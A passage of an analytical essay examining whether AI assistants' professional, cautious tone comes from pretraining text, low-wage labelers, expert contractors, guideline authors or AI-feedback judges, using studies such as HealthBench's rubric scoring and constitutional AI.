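Pretraining text can also affect the assistant through the reward model. A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so training it on labelers' choices may not remove what it learned earlier. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They asked 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply.

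The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement. The researchers found the same contrast in versions of Llama and Gemma that had received no later training.

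They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. In one experiment with about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank for only about the first third of training. In others, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Some of other researchers' models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also kept a clear difference, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the starting model.

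By this standard, InstructGPT's labelers supplied a fair amount of data. Their rankings for 33,000 prompts gave at least 198,000 pairwise comparisons, although comparisons from the same ranking overlap and so carry less information than separate ones. A smaller project might leave much of the starting model's outlook in place, even if all the labelers disagreed with that outlook.

This is the best evidence that labels don't fully determine what a reward model rewards, because Christian and colleagues changed the starting model while keeping the labels the same. It is less informative about class. The tests used one-word replies, and the models in the training experiment were small. Achievement and relationships also don't correspond clearly to professionals and workers, since people in either group can value both.

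### Asking a chatbot to play a hairdresser

Rama and Airoldi examined class more explicitly in 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion app Replika. They had the chatbots play people in different occupations, including humanities professors, computer scientists, hairdressers and construction workers, and asked about their tastes and ways of life. The study drew on Bourdieu's work on habitus, the lasting habits and tastes that people acquire from their social position. The characters' answers followed class patterns, though each chatbot's design also affected the answers.

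These patterns show that the models had learned associations between jobs and tastes, most likely from text about people in those jobs. They don't show which tastes an assistant expresses by default. A chatbot that normally sounds like a human resources department could still portray a construction worker convincingly. A further interview with no assigned role would be more relevant, if readers who didn't know its source could say which character it most resembled.

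Much recent survey work also studies how well models imitate people. *Necessary for What?* (2026), for example, uses Pew data to test how accurately models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, reproduce individual respondents' answers from their demographic details and earlier answers. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), every model tested predicted the political preferences of college-educated participants more accurately than those of other participants. The models may have learned more from text by graduates, or graduates' preferences may be easier to predict from the details given. Predicting these preferences accurately does not mean that the models share them.

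### An experiment to separate labelers from guidelines

Most of these studies compare models with groups of Americans, so they can't show how closely the models' views match those of labelers in Kenya or the Philippines. A Filipino graduate who is paid by the task may share many of an American graduate's views on immigration and very few on religion, but a Pew survey of Americans can't test that. Income groups are especially hard to compare across countries. The $30,000 upper limit of OpinionQA's lowest income group is many times what a Sama worker earned in a year.

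Even American income and education groups are poor substitutes for class as the Ehrenreichs or Wright defined it. A plumber who owns a business may earn more than a social worker, but their incomes don't show whether either controls other people's work. A close resemblance between a model and a group also doesn't show that members of that group caused it.

Researchers could test the cause by training six assistants from the same base model, with the same prompts and candidate answers, while varying the labelers and the guidelines independently. They might recruit salaried professionals and pieceworkers without degrees. In each pool, some labelers would follow guidelines that call for a formal manner, some would follow guidelines that call for a casual one, and the rest would follow guidelines that leave manner out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model answers formally half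 the time and the six assistants turn out as follows.

| Labelers | Guidelines ask for formal answers | Guidelines ask for casual answers | Guidelines don't mention manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried professionals | 85% formal | 20% formal | 70% formal |
| Pieceworkers without degrees | 80% formal | 15% formal | 45% formal |

Here, switching from casual to formal guidelines adds 65 percentage points with either group of labelers. Switching labelers changes the result by only 5 points when the guidelines address manner, but by 25 when they don't. Guideline authors would then control the subjects they wrote about, and labelers would strongly influence the rest. If the original text were the main source, all six figures would stay close to 50%.

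A third pool could be graduates doing piecework in Nairobi or Manila. If they chose formal answers about as often as the salaried professionals when the guidelines didn't mention manner, schooling would explain the preference better than a professional job would. The researchers would need to score tone, hedging, referrals to experts and political opinions separately, since labelers might determine one and the original text another.

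This design would measure the influence of guidelines but not the effect of their authors' class. To measure that effect, the researchers could give professionals and pieceworkers the same brief, such as "write rules for a helpful assistant", and train assistants on each group's guidelines. If those assistants hardly differed, the authors' background would matter little, even if labelers followed the guidelines closely.

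The researchers should run the experiment both with and without gold items, because these would make the groups look alike by removing labelers who disagreed with the guidelines. They would also need several separate teams from each pool, since the unusual taste of one prolific worker could otherwise be mistaken for a class difference. The findings of Bhatia and colleagues suggest varying who writes the demonstrations as well. If labelers only compared answers, they might seem to have no influence on the model's political opinions merely because all the candidate answers took the same side.

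This experiment would be expensive but not prohibitively so. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between two starting models, so a much smaller experiment could underestimate the labelers' influence. Training six assistants on 100,000 comparisons each would take 20,000 hours of labeling at two minutes per comparison. At the $14.50 an hour that Google's American contract workers earned, wages would total $290,000, not including supervision or computing.

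*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) comes close to carrying out half of this design. The researchers used Democrats' and Republicans' answers in OpinionQA to construct artificial feedback from each party, trained models on 500 politically divisive questions and tested them on 160 others. The study varies who does the judging, but it simulates the judges from survey answers, so they have no guidelines to follow or client whose wishes they must guess.

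Outside researchers also couldn't easily reproduce the legal and commercial pressure on a company's guideline authors. A professor who writes "refer medical questions to a doctor" for an experiment risks nothing if the rule is wrong, and might write a different rule if they could be sued over it.

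## What happens to the norms when other people, or models, do the judging

AI companies have been changing who judges their assistants' answers. Since 2025 they have hired doctors, lawyers and other professionals in large numbers. They have also given much of the judging to models, and a few times they have asked the public. Each change is an unplanned test of where the assistants' professional manner comes from, but a rough one, because companies usually changed their guidelines and models in the same period.

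### Professionals for hire

By 2025, people in the industry worried that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable enough for real work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge, explains why companies then turned to professionals. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, but nothing similar can check a financial analysis or an advertisement. So AI companies paid professionals a total of billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work in their fields.

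The recruiter Mercor grew quickly on this demand. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) notes that they included cooks and osteopaths as well as lawyers and doctors. By the time Dagens PS published *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on experts' pay, Mercor claimed over 100,000 experts in its network. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, about twice its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

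Not everyone in a network of 100,000 is at work. Mercor says it pays over $4 million a day at an average of $111 an hour, which comes to about 36,000 hours a day. If the roughly 30,000 professionals it counts each week shared those hours equally, each would work about eight hours a week. These are the company's own figures and come from different months, but they suggest many of these experts judge AI on the side.

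Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that specialists earn $100 an hour or more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports even higher offers.

| Work | Hourly pay, advertised or reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Physicians at Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
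| Poets at Mercor | Up to $150 | Mint |
| A video editor at Mercor | Up to $45 | Mint |
| AI trainers on average | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |

At $150, one hour pays about two-thirds of the monthly pay a Sama worker reported to Arends. But advertisements can promise more than workers get. One company offered Swedish speakers 26 euros an hour or more for labeling, while workers on LinkedIn reported getting as little as 3 euros, according to Dagens PS. Low-paid labeling also continues alongside expert labeling. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) describes finding labelers all over Nairobi in early 2026, including the driver who took him to interview one.

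### What the experts contribute

Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, logs in to Mercor after her day job. According to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, she and about 40 colleagues write tasks based on invented cases, such as drafting the developmental history of a pupil who needs a special education plan. Another team reviews the model's answers. She earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours of working with families.

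Social workers are among the Ehrenreichs' standard examples of the professional class, so the simplest class account depends on labelers like Kozak. But only part of her profession fits the task. She thinks human contact makes up about 70% of good social work, and she once helped a family living in a car by visiting the children every two days and phoning their mother. A model can't learn that kind of contact from a case file, though it can learn how a social worker writes a report, which is the part of the job most like office work.

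Experts like these also do some of the work of guideline authors, because they decide what counts as a good answer, at least for individual questions. The Verge's feature follows Katya, a writer with a graduate degree who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. On her first Mercor project, hundreds of people invented questions for a chatbot, wrote ideal answers and then listed in detail what made each answer ideal.

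Katya had little other control over the job. Mercor required monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her which company the work was for. Managers halted the project after two days and then cancelled it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay when she ran over. By Wright's test, these people control some of the standards but almost none of the conditions under which they write them.

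Recruitment may select for how applicants speak as well as what they know. Bianet reports that applicants are interviewed on video by an AI avatar, which counts their "ums" and "likes", measures how fast they talk and is meant to judge their reasoning partly from their pacing. If those measurements affect hiring, the contractor chooses its raters partly for speaking like professionals. But rejected applicants with doctorates say they see no pattern in who gets through, so the effect may be small.

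Katya's next project was also about manner. Using criteria someone else had written, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. One criterion was whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. This reverses the usual story about Nairobi, because a hard-up graduate writer was judging the tone a company would use with people in poorer countries.

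If labelers' class were the main source of the professional manner, hiring so many professionals should have made it stronger. But in March 2026, well after the hiring of experts had begun, OpenAI released an update to cut unnecessary caveats. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because OpenAI could have told the experts to mark hedging down, and many experts judge whether a legal memo is correct and never rate small talk. Some may also be leaving the judging to AI, since a Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique the AI.

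A shared supplier could also make different assistants alike. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI labs and ordinary businesses draw on the same experts and evaluation methods. Mercor has over 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. If the same few thousand lawyers write criteria for several assistants, those assistants may come to handle legal questions in the same way, whatever each company's guideline authors think.

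### One medical criterion, from physician to score

Criteria written by experts usually go into a rubric that assigns points to each one. The best-documented example is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

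In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test their own company's medical assistant and showed how some of its answers earned points. In one conversation, a user demanded a definitive cause for a headache but refused to give more information. The criteria they show award 5 points for hedging when the answer is uncertain, and 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. The assistant replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little information. It mentioned possible causes from dehydration to infection and said it was essential to consult a healthcare professional.

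Once a physician has written the criterion about professional advice and someone has fixed its value, a model takes over. The usual grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It repeats this for every criterion in a separate request. A program then calculates

score = points for the criteria met / sum of all positive points

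and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The headache answer met both criteria and scored 10/10. Without the referral it would have scored 0.5. "Probably tension, so drink some water and lie down" would have scored 0 even if it was right.

The criterion about professional advice requires two things, and the user got only one. The assistant declined to name a final cause, yet Ravichandran and colleagues awarded all 5 points, citing the referral. In practice, the criterion rewarded sending the user to a professional. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) looked for criteria that bundle several requirements in a related test, HealthBench Professional, and its main detecting model flagged 29.6% of the criteria. The rate varied a lot between detecting models, so the exact figure means little.

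A rubric's weights matter as much as its wording. In another conversation, a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, and deducts 10 for failing to. It also gives 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned only the fluids, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, which became a score of 0. Adding a sentence at the start, such as "call the intensive care team now", would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68.

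It would be wrong to call that a class habit, since the patient might die. The headache is a better test of deference to professionals, because many people would ask a relative first and come to no harm. HealthBench contains many criteria of both kinds. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against HealthBench criteria. To exclude referrals, it repeated part of the analysis without the accuracy and completeness criteria that contained phrases such as "see a doctor" and "call 911". That left 247 summaries, about 7%, with no accuracy or completeness criteria.

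### How far the physicians agree

A physician's referral criterion could reflect medical knowledge, a norm of the profession or one person's caution. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians on whether answers met criteria that HealthBench applies across many conversations. Most answers had two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They ticked "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not hugely more.

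Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, and the criterion they were applying explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed least about hedging (19.2% of cases) and most about whether the assistant should have asked for more information (30.0%).

These results fit the idea that a shared training gives doctors from many countries similar standards. But the physicians were applying written criteria, so the figures measure how consistently they followed a norm, not whether they would have hedged without one. Labelers in Manila might have been just as consistent with the same criteria, but nobody has published that comparison for HealthBench.

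The choice of criteria leaves more room for the authors' own norms. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models sort the shared criteria by type, and the majority classed about 70% as normative, meaning that they require a value judgment and not just a check of facts or procedure. The models differed considerably on this, from 71% to 91%. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's authors chose and weighted their points without a transparent rationale for ranking them. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, however, an outside expert named Shah calls grading against physicians' criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations". Both can be right, since a criterion may be medically sound even though the decision to give it 5 points is a matter of opinion.

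Engineers can also change how much a norm matters, without rewording it, by choosing a different scoring formula. Under HealthBench's rules, an assistant that skips a referral can make up the points on other criteria. *ClinConsensus* describes a stricter scheme, in which an answer that meets fewer than 10 of 30 criteria scores zero.

In HealthBench, professionals' norms therefore shape a score without any low-wage labeler writing the criteria. But the test doesn't separate the professionals' influence from their employer's. OpenAI built it with the doctors and has its own reasons to want the model to refer users to a doctor, because a wrong diagnosis could bring a lawsuit. For a question about headaches, an ethical doctor and a cautious company lawyer would recommend the same answer.

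### From a rubric to a reward

HealthBench is a test, but a company can use the same steps to train an assistant. The assistant writes several answers to a question, and a judging model checks each one against the rubric. Each answer's total replaces the reward model's score.

The effect can be large. If the headache answer scores 1 with the referral and 0.5 without it, and the penalty β is 0.1, training at its theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of the referral by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. An assistant that used to include the referral one time in ten would then include it about 94% of the time. Labelers who compare answers have to prefer referrals repeatedly to produce this change, while here one person writes the criterion once and a model applies it as often as the company likes.

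Anthropic's constitutional training replaces labelers with AI feedback, meaning judgments that a model makes by following written principles. In the version Anthropic published in December 2022, the model wrote an answer, criticized it against a principle and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers, and a judging model chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, much as it would have on labelers' choices.

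In the case of the man who asks whether to lend money to his brother, the judge might apply a principle that favors the answer that better respects the user's right to decide. The judge compares "No, you won't see it again" with the longer answer about finances and written agreements, and gives the longer one a probability of 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. No labeler has seen the answers, so none has had to suppress her own opinion.

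The principle doesn't specify what respect for a decision sounds like. Coyne points out that the designers choose the principles, but the model interprets the words based on the text it was first trained on. AI feedback therefore gives that text another way to influence an assistant. If the text mostly associates respect with tact and qualification, the judge will reward tactful, qualified answers, though the people who wrote the principle may have wanted a short, frank answer that ended with "but it's your money".

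### Who trained the judge

If an assistant keeps its professional tone when low-wage labelers no longer judge it, that is evidence that the tone didn't come from them. Claude is an imperfect test of this, because Anthropic's 2022 method used AI feedback for harmlessness but still relied on people's comparisons to teach the model what was helpful. Potash found the rhetoric of corporate management in a book that Claude wrote, even though Anthropic had used written principles for years. But a helpful tone could easily have come from the people who made those comparisons, most of whom were probably Americans.

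A bigger difficulty is that the judging model has usually been shaped by earlier training. Suppose labelers in 2022 slightly preferred padded, courteous answers. The company trains a model on their choices and later uses it to judge a new one. The new model then learns to give padded, courteous answers based on the preferences of people whose contracts ended years ago. Something similar happened when Bhatia and colleagues trained a model on conversations with GPT-3.5, and it picked up GPT-3.5's neutrality. GPT-4.1, the usual HealthBench grader, had also been through OpenAI's training before it graded any answers.

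Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the rubric fixed, with no mention of tone, and changing the judge. They would compare a judge trained only on the original text with judges trained on labels from different groups. If all of them favored the formal answer, the original text would be the most likely source. If only the judges trained on labels did, the earlier labelers and their guidelines would again seem the more likely source. The comparison would be messy because models without later training are hard to survey and may be just as bad at following grading instructions.

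Coyne mentions another technique that could help, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a model infers written principles from people's choices. Researchers could apply it separately to the choices of labelers in Nairobi and salaried professionals in San Francisco, none of whom had seen any guidelines, and compare the two lists of principles. If "refer the user to a qualified expert" appeared on only one list, that would be better evidence about whether class affects the norms than the labelers' pay is.

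For now, AI feedback weakens the claim that an assistant needs low-wage labelers to sound professional, but it can't rule out that they contributed. Companies have a strong reason to keep using AI feedback, because early studies found that models' rankings cost much less than people's and did about as well or better on benchmarks.

### Asking the public

A company can also keep the judging model and change who writes the principles it applies. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an assistant should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the constitution Anthropic's staff had written.

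The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Yet the two models performed about equally well on language and math tests and showed similar political leanings on OpinionQA. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. Anthropic later added a principle about disability from the project to Claude's constitution.

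This is the closest anyone has come to replacing the guideline authors with people of other classes at the same company. A cross-section of Americans includes far more nurses' aides and truck drivers than Anthropic's staff does, so the small political difference is evidence against the view that the authors' class decides an assistant's opinions. But Anthropic's researchers still combined the statements and rewrote them as principles, and a model still interpreted the principles in each case. The tests also didn't measure register or hedging, so an assistant could follow the public's rules and still sound like a corporate professional.

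In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 members of the public from various countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions and give their reasons. It then compared their choices with the answers that best fit its Model Spec and reported that people largely agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or declined others.

Broad agreement suggests that the norms in the Model Spec aren't peculiar to the people who wrote it. The agreement may also reflect the choices on offer. If all the answers to a question about euthanasia were polite and carefully balanced, participants could only say which of those they liked best. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority, because OpenAI kept the final decision.

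PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Elle and Ghafouri and colleagues used, is from academic research published in 2024. About 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. The researchers recorded each person's background, so others can compare how ratings differ between groups. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues cite it in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* as an early effort to map how values differ among people from 75 countries.

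No company had promised to change an assistant because of PRISM. A company that trained an assistant on it would draw on a far wider range of people than usual, but Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores, so some of what the assistant learned would be noise.

### New labelers or new authors

Critics of AI companies often ask for a more diverse pool of labelers. Coyne replies that this concern is "misplaced" if labelers are only there to extend the designers' judgment. If the company keeps selecting people who can apply its own taste, it will get the same labels even if it hires in more countries.

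The imaginary workforce described earlier, in which only 30% of labelers liked the guideline authors' style, shows how much depends on the guidelines. Suppose a reformer either replaces those labelers with a pool in which 60% like that style, or keeps them and rewrites the guidelines to favor the opposite style.

| Share of cases the guidelines settle | Change in labels from new labelers | Change in labels from new guidelines |
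|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11 percentage points | 63 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

So the reformers' proposal has some merit. New labelers make more difference than new rules when the guidelines lack detail, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 project. When the guidelines are detailed, new labelers change little unless they also help write them.

A company has good reasons to hire diverse labelers if it wants them to tell it something it doesn't know. Coyne draws on philosophers who argue that only people in a particular position may be able to foresee how a decision will hurt them. A company that wants to avoid such harms needs labelers from many positions, even if their numbers don't match the population.

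A method called jury learning, which Coyne also discusses, models each labeler separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide a case, and in what proportions. A developer could, for instance, give more jury seats to the people a hateful comment targets. This preserves differences that are lost when labels are averaged into a single reward score, but the developer still decides who is on the jury.

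Other reformers want to change the guidelines themselves. In *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*, Okolo and Tano (2024) object that labelers often have to fit what they see into Western categories, such as American racial classifications that make little sense where the labelers live. Okolo and Tano propose adapting guidelines to the norms of the regions where labelers work, and letting labelers help create and refine them.

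Having labelers help write the guidelines would address Coyne's point directly, since it would make them authors. Adapting the guidelines to the labelers' location is harder to defend for an assistant with users all over the world. Guidelines adapted to Nairobi make sense for Kenyan users, but someone in Ohio has no particular reason to want advice based on Kenyan norms, just as the learners in Malaysia had none to want Katya's idea of a suitable tone. It would be more consistent to adapt the guidelines to the user's region and hire labelers who know it.

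Arzberger and colleagues suggest recording labelers' values and circumstances along with their judgments, so that a system can account for where each judgment came from. They also warn of the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which a few people's preferences shape a model for everyone. They apply the phrase both to labelers and to the people who write the labelers' guidelines, but the remedy depends on which group's preferences shape the model. If a dozen people at headquarters wrote the rules, recording the values of 10,000 labelers won't reveal much about whose norms the assistant learned.

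Better treatment doesn't necessarily give labelers any say either. Okolo and Tano praise Karya, which pays rural Indians 20 times the minimum wage for data work and offers them ownership and royalties. A labeler could receive all of that and still have to mark the client's preferred answer as correct.

Labelers' organizations have mainly asked for better treatment. According to Koebler, the Data Labelers Association in Kenya wants higher pay, better mental health care, better benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. None of these demands would give labelers a say in what counts as a good answer, which is understandable when they often earn a few dollars a day. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labeling pornography and then work a second job as the hidden human behind sex chatbots, playing whatever character the software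 assigned him.

The demand about non-disclosure agreements comes closest to addressing the content of the work. Labelers who could speak freely could tell outsiders what the guidelines contain and which parts they disagree with. Mercor's experts already write some of the criteria, and they didn't have to campaign for this because clients wanted to buy their judgment. Their influence ends with the project, and the client can discard whatever they write.
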